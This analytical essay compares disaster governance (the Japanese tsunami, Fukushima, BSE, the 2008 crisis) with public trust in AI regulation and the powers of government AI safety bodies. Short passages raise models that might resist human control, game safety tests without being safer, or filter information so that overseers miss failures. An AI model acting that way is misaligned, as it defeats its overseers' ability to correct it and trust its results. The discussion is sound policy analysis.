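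Crikey quotes another economist, Edward Glaeser, who uses Kahn's work to explain why two earthquakes in 2010 had such different death tolls. Chile's earthquake, at magnitude 8.8, released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's, at 7.0, yet about 550 people died in Chile and an estimated 300,000 in Haiti. Glaeser credits Chile's more capable government. Chile did have strict building rules, but the comparison exaggerates their effect because Haiti was much poorer and its earthquake struck close to the crowded capital, while Chile's began offshore.

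Kahn's results have the same weakness as the pandemic regressions. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012) summarises earlier research as showing fewer casualties in countries with higher incomes, less inequality, less corruption and more democracy. These traits tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. However, it is easier to see how institutions would save lives in an earthquake than in a pandemic. A corrupt inspector can approve a weak building, and occupants who trust each other may still not learn of the danger until it collapses.

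### Neighbours in the 2011 tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-east Japan caused a tsunami that killed more than 18,400 people. Residents had about 40 minutes before the first waves arrived. Young and healthy people could walk to high ground, but many older people needed someone to warn or carry them. Officials could not reach everyone in time, so ties between neighbours should have mattered a great deal.

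The political scientist Daniel Aldrich has tested this idea several times. In *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, Aldrich and Sawada (2015) compared 133 coastal municipalities, where the tsunami killed between zero and 10% of residents. A summary in The Living Library reports that places with more trust and interaction had lower death rates, after adjustment for wave height, seawall height and other factors. But Aida, Hikichi and colleagues (2017) note in *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* that Aldrich and Sawada used low crime as their measure of social ties. Low crime may reflect an older population rather than trust among residents.

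*Substitute or Complement* (Ye and Aldrich, 2019) studied 561 flooded neighbourhoods averaging about 1,400 residents. It combined the number of community centres, other public facilities and non-profit organisations per head into an index of social capital. A neighbourhood one unit higher on the index, slightly less than one standard deviation, had a death rate 0.26 percentage points lower. The average rate was 2.3%. The benefit was concentrated in neighbourhoods with less education and lower-status jobs, where the reduction was 0.68 points greater than in middling ones.

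Ye and Aldrich also conclude that social capital protected only older people, but this result probably comes from a unit error. They list average death rates of 4.629 for people aged 65 and over and 0.013 for younger people. The first number is a percentage, but the second must be a proportion, equal to 1.3%, because otherwise the two groups could not average 2.3%. Ye and Aldrich seem to have put both numbers into one regression without converting them, since they report an age gap of 4.616 points, which is 4.629 minus 0.013. Any benefit to younger people would then look a hundred times smaller than it was.

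*How social infrastructure saves lives* (Aldrich, 2023) later analysed nearly the same data, separating meeting places from non-profit organisations. The table shows changes in the death rate among people over 65.

| Difference between neighbourhoods | Change in death rate (percentage points) | Probability of a link this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami 1 metre higher | +0.36 | Under 0.1% |
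| 1 kilometre farther from the sea | −0.87 | 0.1% |
| Seawall 1 metre higher | −0.23 | 4% |
| One more community centre, library or park per 1,000 residents | −0.15 | 5% |
| One more non-profit organisation per 1,000 residents | +0.68 | 0.1% |

Neighbourhoods with more meeting places had fewer deaths, but those with more non-profits had more, although the earlier index had counted both as social capital. Japanese non-profits include medical and welfare organisations, so neighbourhoods with many of them may have had frailer residents. The result for meeting places is also uncertain. When Aldrich matched 138 neighbourhoods that had many meeting places with similar ones that had fewer, the death rate was 1.1 points lower in the first group, but chance would produce a difference that large about 15% of the time.

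Aldrich calculates that a new meeting place could save 26 older people for $1 million, while another metre of seawall could save 40 for $5 million. The estimate of 26 seems far too high. About 30% of residents were over 65, so lowering their death rate by 0.15 percentage points would prevent less than one death in an average neighbourhood. Saving 26 people would require a population of more than 50,000 and, at one per 1,000 residents, more than 50 new meeting places.

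Aida and colleagues asked people about their own ties, which none of the studies above did. They surveyed older residents of one coastal district seven months before the disaster. Of the 860 people they followed, 33 died on the day. People who met friends had about twice the odds of dying that day compared with people who met none, but with so few deaths, the data are compatible with anything from half the odds to eight times the odds. Over the next three years, survivors who met friends died at less than half the rate of those who did not.

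The neighbourhood studies and the survey could both be right. Someone who goes back to carry a neighbour uphill may save that person but drown. Close ties could therefore lower a neighbourhood's death rate while putting the most helpful residents in more danger. Aida and colleagues think this may have happened, and that some people may also have died waiting for others to come.

Rebuilding depended on a different kind of tie. *It's Who You Know* (Aldrich, 2016) compared about 40 municipalities and found that the best predictor of recovery was how many powerful politicians represented the area in the national government. In an article for The Open University, Aldrich explains that these politicians pushed the bureaucracy to send aid. Here the people who had to act were officials in Tokyo. But if influential towns got help at the expense of others, giving every town more influence would not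 have sped up recovery overall.

Elstow (2020), in *Book Review*, also questions how Aldrich's book *Black Wave* compares recoveries. After three years, the town of Ofunato scored 99 out of 100 on a recovery index and Futaba scored 49. The book treats this gap as evidence about networks and governance, but Futaba is next to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and nobody was allowed to live there.

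### Fukushima

In 2008, three years before the Fukushima Daiichi disaster, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences assumed about 6. Managers received the warning but asked for further study instead of strengthening the site. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure only four days before waves of roughly that height flooded the emergency generators and three reactors lost their cooling.

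A commission set up by the Japanese parliament held 900 hours of hearings on the Fukushima accident. It concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. *Japanese report*, published by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, quotes the commission's finding that regulators let operators apply the rules voluntarily. The agency also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its independence had failed years before the tsunami.

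World Nuclear News, a nuclear industry news service, interpreted the report differently. Its article *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* says that the commission blamed Japanese culture and singled out no organisation. If so, a new regulator with the same culture would not help much. But culture cannot explain why one Japanese company prepared and another did not. Another company's plant at Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and had the same regulator. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely when a wave of about 13 metres hit.

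Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds* reports that Parliament passed a law in June 2012 to replace the agency and a second safety body with a single regulator, and that it strengthened the new regulator's independence before the vote. In 2024 that regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, showed that it could refuse an operator when it rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because there might be an active fault beneath it.

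### BSE in Britain

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) in 1986. It spread through feed made partly from the remains of other cattle. The government banned such feed in 1988, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food. Its scientific advisers thought the danger to people was remote, and ministers told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of television cameras.

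On 20 March 1996 the UK government announced that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in ten people. Beef sales collapsed, and within a week the European Union had banned British beef exports. The disease has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

A public inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied, but had believed the risk was remote and had been too anxious to prevent panic. The inquiry judged most of the government's measures sensible but said officials were sometimes slow to introduce them and did not enforce them well. More than 40,000 cattle born after the feed ban developed the disease. Reassurance probably made enforcement harder, because a slaughterhouse worker who has heard that beef is safe has less reason to remove every piece of spinal cord.

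The government therefore failed in administration and candour before the public lost trust in it. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both farmers' prosperity and food safety, so each warning to consumers harmed the industry the ministry was supposed to support. Britons had mostly believed the ministry, and more trust would not have kept infected material out of the feed.

Parliament created the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000. It reports to no single minister and can publish the advice it gives to government, so ministers cannot quietly ignore a warning. This restored independence and openness, but not permanently, because in 2010 a new government took responsibility for nutrition and much of food labelling in England away from the agency.

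### The 2008 financial crisis

In finance, some experts saw part of the danger but lacked the power to act on it. In 1998 Brooksley Born, head of the American futures regulator, proposed examining privately traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. The Treasury, the central bank and the securities regulator all objected, and in 2000 Congress put most of these contracts beyond the futures regulator's reach. The insurer AIG later used such contracts to sell huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage investments. In September 2008 it could not meet its obligations, and the central bank lent it $85 billion.

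Supervisors' independence from the firms they oversaw was also weak. American lenders had some choice of supervisor, and the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it could lose income if strict supervision drove them to another agency. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office's supervision in 2007.

Regulators can also fail to act when they have the authority. The US Federal Reserve had been able to restrict abusive mortgages since 1994 but did not issue broad rules until July 2008. That October, its former chairman, Alan Greenspan, admitted he had been wrong to expect lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders. Experts disagreed about the danger, as they did about lockdowns, and those who were less worried were in charge.

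Ordinary people's trust mattered once the financial crisis began. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a British bank. Deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full, so anyone who expected others to withdraw had good reason to do the same. The queues ended after the government guaranteed all deposits. The government could do this with a credible promise to pay, without restoring people's trust in the bank.

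*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, describes how governments responded to the 2008 financial crisis. The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation and abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. Basel III, an international agreement, raised the amount of capital banks must hold to absorb losses. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators, replaced a weaker forum.

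Regulators now score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a high enough score automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements. An automatic rule helps because a regulator may not dare to challenge a highly profitable bank.

### Must reform build on what already exists?

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governance created after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring. They see little chance of binding global rules for AI until a disaster makes inaction untenable, so they want governments to prepare institutions and draft agreements beforehand.

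They base this on three cases. When the 2008 financial crisis began, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could act quickly. The WannaCry malware attack of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. It led to stronger national cyber defence but little international governance. COVID-19 is their example of failure, because the WHO could not enforce anything and governments blamed each other.

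The conclusion is plausible, but three cases cannot establish it. Wilkinson and colleagues chose them for their variety, knowing how each had turned out. The financial crisis also harmed all the major economies at once and had a cause that regulators understood, and these features, rather than existing institutions, may explain the outcome. The WHO was also an existing institution, with experts and a monitoring system. If it is excluded as too weak, the finding is hard to use, because nobody can be sure which institutions are strong enough until a crisis tests them.

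WannaCry is also a loose fit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was less than a year old, and an independent researcher stopped the attack by registering a web address. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Wilkinson and colleagues also judge success mainly by whether reform followed, and they acknowledge that people still dispute how well the financial response worked.

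Fukushima and BSE suggest that governments can keep a regulator's expertise while changing who controls it. In both cases, the government replaced the responsible body because it was too close to the industry, but the new agency took over many of its staff. Giving the existing regulator more power would have left it too close to the industry.

### Where trust still matters

When only a few organisations must act, administrative capacity matters more than the public's general trust. Besides staff and money, the regulator needs the power to demand information and stop dangerous work, and enough independence to use that power. Expertise is also necessary, but at Fukushima and in American finance, nobody with authority acted on useful warnings.

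This judgement depends more on how these risks work than on the number of cases. Fukushima, BSE and the financial crisis are famous because regulators failed. Regulators who prevent an accident get much less attention, so we cannot easily tell how often a regulator's weak independence does no harm, or how often a strong regulator fails anyway.

Advanced AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies build the most capable models. It becomes more like a pandemic when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, because many more firms and users must behave responsibly and a regulator cannot watch them all.

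Even when only a few people or organizations have to act, a regulator needs political backing. Strict rules impose costs now to prevent a disaster that may never come, and politicians can weaken an agency that voters do not value. Distrust can also keep a regulator's approvals from taking effect. Japan's new nuclear authority cleared two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2017, but they stayed shut for years, partly because the local governor had not agreed to restart them.

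Regulators also depend on what firms tell them. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. A company is more likely to report a problem if it trusts the regulator to protect its secrets and treat an honest report fairly. But a relationship that is too comfortable leads back to regulatory capture. Aviation deals with this by separating reporting from punishment. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to discipline them.

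Governments must also trust each other or be able to check what others do. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China would not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to its models' weights, and that the United States sees little reason to bind its own companies by treaty. Rivals can still agree on something narrower, as they did on nuclear safety. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within five months, negotiators at the International Atomic Energy Agency completed a treaty requiring countries to report accidents that could send radiation across a border, and the Soviet Union signed it.

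## Public trust and the governing of AI

An AI regulator needs political backing, and pollsters have begun to ask people whom they trust to regulate AI. The answers are easy to misread because surveys of "trust in AI" mix up trust in the AI systems, in the companies that build them, and in the government as their regulator. Someone may use a chatbot at work every day, suspect that its maker puts profit before safety, and doubt that the government could do much about it.

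### Systems, companies and governments

Trust in AI systems, in AI companies and in government should each affect something different. People who trust AI systems are likely to use them more. People who trust AI companies should see less need for rules, while people who trust the government should expect rules to work better. A fall in "trust in AI" could therefore mean less use of chatbots, more demand for regulation, or neither.

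*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output or giving them information. The share was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. People everywhere had more faith in the systems' technical ability than in their safety.

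Trust in companies is harder to measure. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, by the polling company Ipsos, reports that 48% of people across 30 countries trust that companies using AI will keep their data safe. The question covers every company that uses AI, including banks and shops, so the result is weak evidence of how much people trust the few companies that build the most capable models.

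Governments also use AI themselves, which is the subject of the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). Trust in the government as a user of AI is different from trust in it as a regulator. Someone may object to an agency using AI to decide who gets benefits and still want the government to regulate the technology. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, but this does not mean that they want the companies to write the rules.

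The different kinds of trust overlap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a Thai study in which people's trust in the government's AI depended largely on their trust in the government.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, mostly by phone or in person, and 3,605 Americans in March. Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% had some or a lot of trust, and a median of 32% had little or none.

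Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries, mostly online, whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. An average of 54% said they did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data about AI. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%.

The two averages are almost the same, but the results for individual countries differ. The first column comes from Poushter and colleagues and the second from Ipsos.

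| Country | Trust their country to regulate AI effectively | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% |
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| Canada | 64% | 40% |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% |
| Spain | 55% | 55% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% |

Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two sets of answers is only about 0.3. The wording may explain some of this, since a Canadian might trust Canada, with its courts and agencies, but not the government of the day. The samples also differ, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss rural and less educated people. A researcher testing whether trusting countries regulate AI better could easily get different answers from the two surveys.

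Most people also depend on foreign regulators, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union.

Americans' confidence in their own government to regulate AI has fallen slightly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Only 47% expressed distrust in the international survey in March 2025, but that question named "the United States" rather than its government, so the 20-point difference is not evidence of a sudden fall in trust.

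The overall change was small because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the share without confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. In the meantime, a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one. In most of the 25 countries in the international survey, supporters of the governing party also had more trust in their country to regulate AI. Many people seem to base their answers more on the party in power than on any regulator.

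### Does trust make people want rules?

Most people want governments to regulate AI, including many who doubt that governments will do it well. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% thought regulation was necessary, while only 43% thought their country's existing laws were enough.

Respondents can agree that AI needs regulation without giving anything up, so questions that force a choice are more informative, though the answers depend on the wording. In an Ipsos and Google survey reported by Stanford HAI, 58% thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% chose protecting industries through regulation. The wording probably favoured innovation because it set medical progress against the interests of existing industries.

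Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, set innovation against people's safety instead and got the opposite result. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for governing AI. The proposals aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Proposals gained only about 3 points each for coming from governments and for applying internationally.

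If people want rules because they distrust companies, and expect rules to work because they trust the government, then trust in companies should lower support for regulation and trust in government should raise it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, tested this with a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. They measured support for slowing AI development with three questions, and support for banning some advanced AI with three more. The table shows the results for slowing AI. The last two columns, which also adjust for age, income, politics and other characteristics, give the change in support, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation rise in the measure on the left.

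| | Simple correlation | Adjusted for the other kinds of trust | Also adjusted for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | −0.28 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.60 | | +0.51 |

Among people with equal trust in AI companies and AI systems, those who trusted the government more were slightly more in favour of slowing AI down. Measuring only trust in government would have shown the opposite, because across all respondents, those who trusted the government more were less in favour of slowing AI. They also tended to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI systems (0.62), and people who trust those see less need for restrictions.

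The result for distrust of companies fits the theory better. People who distrusted companies wanted AI to slow down, although adjusting for perceived risk cut that link by about half. That may be because people who distrust the companies expect more harm from their products. Distrust of companies had no clear link with support for bans once Bullock and colleagues adjusted for the other kinds of trust.

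Support for slowing AI seems to depend more on believing that rules can work than on trusting the government itself. Bullock and colleagues' main measure of trust in government included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Its link with support for slowing AI was 0.23, compared with 0.09 without those questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans surveyed in 2023 gave governments an average of 3.09 for trust but 4.79 for the power to enforce rules on AI development effectively.

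Part of the stronger link may be an artefact of how people answer surveys. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so they would agree both that governments can enforce rules and that AI should slow down. The survey also measured everything at the same time, so it cannot show that either kind of trust causes support for regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between general support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, at least about government. Both adjusted for how risky people thought AI was, which left a link of only 0.08 with trust in government in the American study. In both studies, people who saw more risk were more supportive. The studies also asked different questions. Someone who wants very light rules can agree that AI "requires regulation" but will probably not want to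 slow it down.

Trust did affect whom people wanted to write the rules. People who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for government over technology firms, while those who trusted technology firms more preferred government only slightly. Lundgren and Tallberg treat these results as exploratory, and they asked about trust after showing people the proposals, which could have influenced the answers.

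### Does low trust block action on AI?

Voters who expect a regulator to fail have little reason to reward the politicians who create it or to defend its budget. If trust shifts between parties' supporters with each election, the next government can please its own supporters by weakening the agency. Distrust of the state may also lead people to accept rules written by companies. In Brazil, where only 36% trusted their country to regulate AI in the Pew survey, respondents slightly preferred having technology firms write the rules to having the government do it. Lundgren and Tallberg cite research showing that people turn to private alternatives where the state is poorly equipped.

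The United States is the best evidence on the other side. It had the lowest trust in the Ipsos survey, but Americans have not given up on regulation. In another survey reported by Stanford HAI, 41% feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27% feared it would go too far. The first group was larger in every state. Stanford HAI also notes that state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation.

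That record shows that legislators can act on AI in a country with very little trust in its national government. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because Americans may trust their state governments more than the federal one, and a large number of bills does not mean that any of them makes advanced AI safer.

High trust may reduce the pressure to act, because people who believe the government is already handling AI have less reason to demand new laws. Indians had the most trust in their own country's ability to regulate AI of the 25 publics in the Pew survey, but the lowest support for regulation of the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied. Average support in India was 4.77 out of 7, compared with 5.40 in the United States and 5.54 in the United Kingdom. Gillespie and colleagues likewise found that people in emerging economies, who trust AI more, were more likely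 to think existing safeguards were adequate.

Factors other than low trust probably explain much of the gap between what people want and what governments do. In the seven-country experiment, the least popular combination was national rules written by technology firms and aimed at innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg consider this close to current American policy, which they found does not match Americans' preferences. Lobbying may be part of the reason, as in other industries with few firms. In the experiment, well-paid, highly educated professionals, a group that includes most policymakers, had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than people with none of those advantages, by about 8 points.

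Low trust therefore seems a poor explanation for why a society fails to pass AI laws. Trust may matter more once the laws exist, especially where inspectors cannot check whether the many firms and users covered by the rules follow them. None of these surveys measured whether people who trust the regulator comply.

### What high trust may reflect

High trust can rarely reflect a record of good AI oversight, because few countries had much of a record when Pew and Ipsos ran their surveys in early 2025. In India, 89% of respondents trusted the country to regulate AI, but 35% had heard nothing about AI and another 19% did not say whether they had. Even if the remaining 46% all trusted India to regulate AI, the other 43 points must have come from those two groups.

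People who know little about AI regulation may rely on their general opinion of whoever is in charge. Among Poles with a favourable view of the European Union, 61% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view.

Optimism about AI may also raise trust. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the gap was 51% to 16%. The influence could also run the other way, since people who trust the regulator have less reason to worry.

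Optimism about AI explains much less of the difference in trust between countries. Similar shares of Australians and Greeks were mainly concerned about AI (49% and 47%) or mainly excited (13% and 10%). Yet 65% of Australians trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 22% of Greeks. Across all 25 countries, the share who were mainly excited accounts for roughly 15% of the variation in trust.

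In some countries, people may hesitate to criticise the government to a stranger. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest support for regulation in China, which they class as a closed autocracy. Chinese respondents also rated every type of proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did, and their answers varied much less. The researchers attribute the high ratings to national habits in answering surveys, but caution could produce the same pattern. When respondents had to choose between proposals, those in China had the strongest preference for government over technology firms. That preference may be sincere, or choosing the firms may have felt like criticising the state.

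Singapore's 81% is just as hard to interpret. Its civil service is unusually effective, which is a good reason to trust it, but Singapore also restricts protest and the press, so some respondents may have hidden their distrust. Researchers could test this with a list experiment. They would show half of the respondents three harmless statements, show the other half the same three plus "I trust the government to regulate AI", and ask each person only how many statements they agree with. If the averages were 1.5 and 2.0, about half of the people would agree with the added statement, and nobody would have had to reveal whether they did. A result far below 81% would suggest that people had hidden their distrust in the original survey.

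Low trust is also a poor guide to the quality of oversight. Germany and Greece share the European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, but 70% of Germans and only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI. Most of the law's provisions had not yet taken effect at the time of the survey, so respondents could not have known whether German agencies would enforce it better than Greek ones.

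## What governments can do about advanced AI today

Opinion surveys can't show whether a government would cope with an AI emergency. Its staff, laws and past actions are better evidence, but researchers who study them have no agreed way to tell which governments are succeeding.

### No equivalent of excess deaths

Excess mortality works as a measure because a death is a clear event, many countries record nearly all of them, and earlier years show how many to expect. Harm from AI is harder to measure because it can take many forms, such as fraud, suicide or a power cut, and victims may not know that AI was involved. For example, someone who loses their savings to a caller may never learn that the voice was synthetic. Earlier years are also a poor guide to how much harm to expect, because AI systems and the number of people using them change so quickly.

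The worst harms are even harder to measure because they are rare or have never happened. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1% chance each year in one country and a 5% chance in another. The first country has a 95% chance of avoiding one for five years, and the second has a 77% chance. Both could easily go five years without a disaster, and that would be little evidence of which was safer.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger itself, for example for testing whether a model would resist human control. Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

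Most comparisons count institutions, laws or reported incidents, and all three can mislead. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. For example, it counts as one institution whether it has ten staff or two hundred, and whether or not companies let it test their models. The Global Health Security Index had a similar problem because it recorded plans and laboratories but didn't show whether they would work in an epidemic.

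A count of AI laws gives the same weight to Japan's law, which mainly promotes the technology, and the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties on companies and fines those that break them. It also doesn't measure enforcement.

Reported incidents come closer to measuring harm but, like reported COVID-19 deaths, they miss cases that nobody notices or makes public. Suppose one country has 200 AI failures in a year and 5% become public, while another has 50 and 40% become public. The first country reports 10 incidents and the second reports 20, so the first looks twice as safe despite having four times as many failures.

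### How ready are 24 countries?

The broadest recent comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from two Chinese universities and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance wrote it with the conference's staff, and one of the report's three leaders was a Cambridge academic. The contributors included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI.

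The researchers examined 24 countries using public documents available by 31 August 2026. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, and described the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not combine the indicators into a national score or ranking.

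The table shows results for four abilities a government would need in an emergency. The last column shows what a country needs to reach the second-highest tier.

| Ability | Share of countries with stable arrangements | Number out of 24 | What a country needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI systems | Under 40% | At most 9 | Published results from attempts to make a model misbehave and from tests of whole systems or agents (one of two routes) |
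| Incident reporting | About 25% | About 6 | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report and published records of incidents handled |
| Emergency response | About 40% | About 10 | A plan that covers AI, an exercise or real case, and arrangements for coordination, recovery or review |
| Cross-border notification and exercises | Under 30% | At most 7 | A multinational exercise involving AI, and a sharing agreement or joint warning |

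About two-thirds of countries had stable arrangements for monitoring AI dangers, and a similar share had them for writing standards. Only about a fifth had them for controlling how companies deploy AI. To meet that standard, a country needed a public authority that had suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. Many more governments can therefore monitor AI risks than have shown they can stop a dangerous product.

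This method is better than counting laws, because several indicators require evidence that officials have used their powers. But some criteria are odd. A country can qualify as having stable testing arrangements because companies publish their own tests, even if its government has never tested a model. A country with a good reporting system but no incidents to handle cannot reach the top two tiers for incident reporting.

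The study also relies on what governments publish, as the Global Health Security Index did. The World Internet Conference warns that an arrangement may exist even if no evidence of it is found. Governments that publish less will tend to look less prepared, especially on emergency plans, which they may have good reason to keep secret.

Rich countries were better prepared overall, but the sample included only three low-income or lower-middle-income countries. Including more countries would not show that preparation reduces harm, because the study did not measure harm.

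### Why fewer visible incidents may not mean more safety

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared government capacity with reported AI incidents. The title refers to the chancellors of imperial China, who could shape decisions by controlling what information reached the emperor. Niu worries that officials and AI systems that filter information today could keep the people formally in charge from learning about failures.

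The study followed ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. It measured digital capacity with a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. It used the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports, to record whether each country had at least one incident each year. Comparing each country with itself over time removed the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as language or legal system.

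When a country's online services improved by 0.1 on the index, the database was about 10 percentage points less likely to contain an incident there the following year. A link this strong would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. In a second analysis, the same improvement went with 47% lower odds of a recorded incident. That result passed the usual 5% threshold, but it was based on only six countries, because the method leaves out those with an incident in every year or in none. In a separate analysis, digital capacity had no clear link with the number of incidents per head.

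The evidence is therefore weak, and because the United Nations updates its index only every two years, the yearly figures contain less information than they seem to. The index is also an awkward measure of capacity here, because many AI incidents involve private companies' products. Improving a government's online services, such as its tax website, would not stop newspapers from reporting a self-driving car crash.

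Even if the link is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Capable governments may prevent failures, or they may handle complaints internally so that fewer become public. Niu stresses that either would result in few publicly known failures, and gives two examples from countries with very good digital services. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically accused welfare recipients of owing money and left them to prove otherwise. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

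These cases show that efficient digital administration can harm many people before the government corrects it. They are less convincing as examples of hidden failure, because journalists and Australia's ombudsman were already investigating Robodebt in early 2017. The government still kept the central part of the scheme going until late 2019, and the main problem by then was that ministers did not act on what was publicly known. Both schemes also used much simpler technology than advanced AI.

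### Three bodies with different powers

Most companies building the most capable models outside China are American, so the three bodies compared here oversee many of the same firms. The budget figures are from 2024 and 2025 and don't cover exactly the same things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
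| Part of | The science and technology ministry | The European Commission | The Commerce Department |
| Budget | About £66 million a year | About €46.5 million to set up | Up to $10 million set aside by Congress in 2024 |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement, or by legal demand | By agreement with companies |
| Power to restrict a model | None | Yes, through the Commission | None |

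The British institute's main strength is expertise. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, an unusually large team for a government body of this kind. That December it published its first report on trends in advanced AI, which drew on research into more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference. Companies have let it test some models before release. But if it found a dangerous fault, it could only warn the company and ministers, who might not act. Engineers at Fukushima gave a correct warning, but the people they warned did not act on it.

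The American centre works in a similar way with much less money. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major models before and after release. The government renamed it in 2025 and put more emphasis on helping American industry. It works closely with the companies but has no legal power over them. Bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

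The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists, but only some worked on the safety of advanced models. The office also promotes AI in Europe, which gives it a conflict of interest like that of Britain's agriculture ministry during the BSE crisis.

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, as The Next Web reported that month, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model and fine a company that refuses, whereas a company can decline a similar request from the British or American body.

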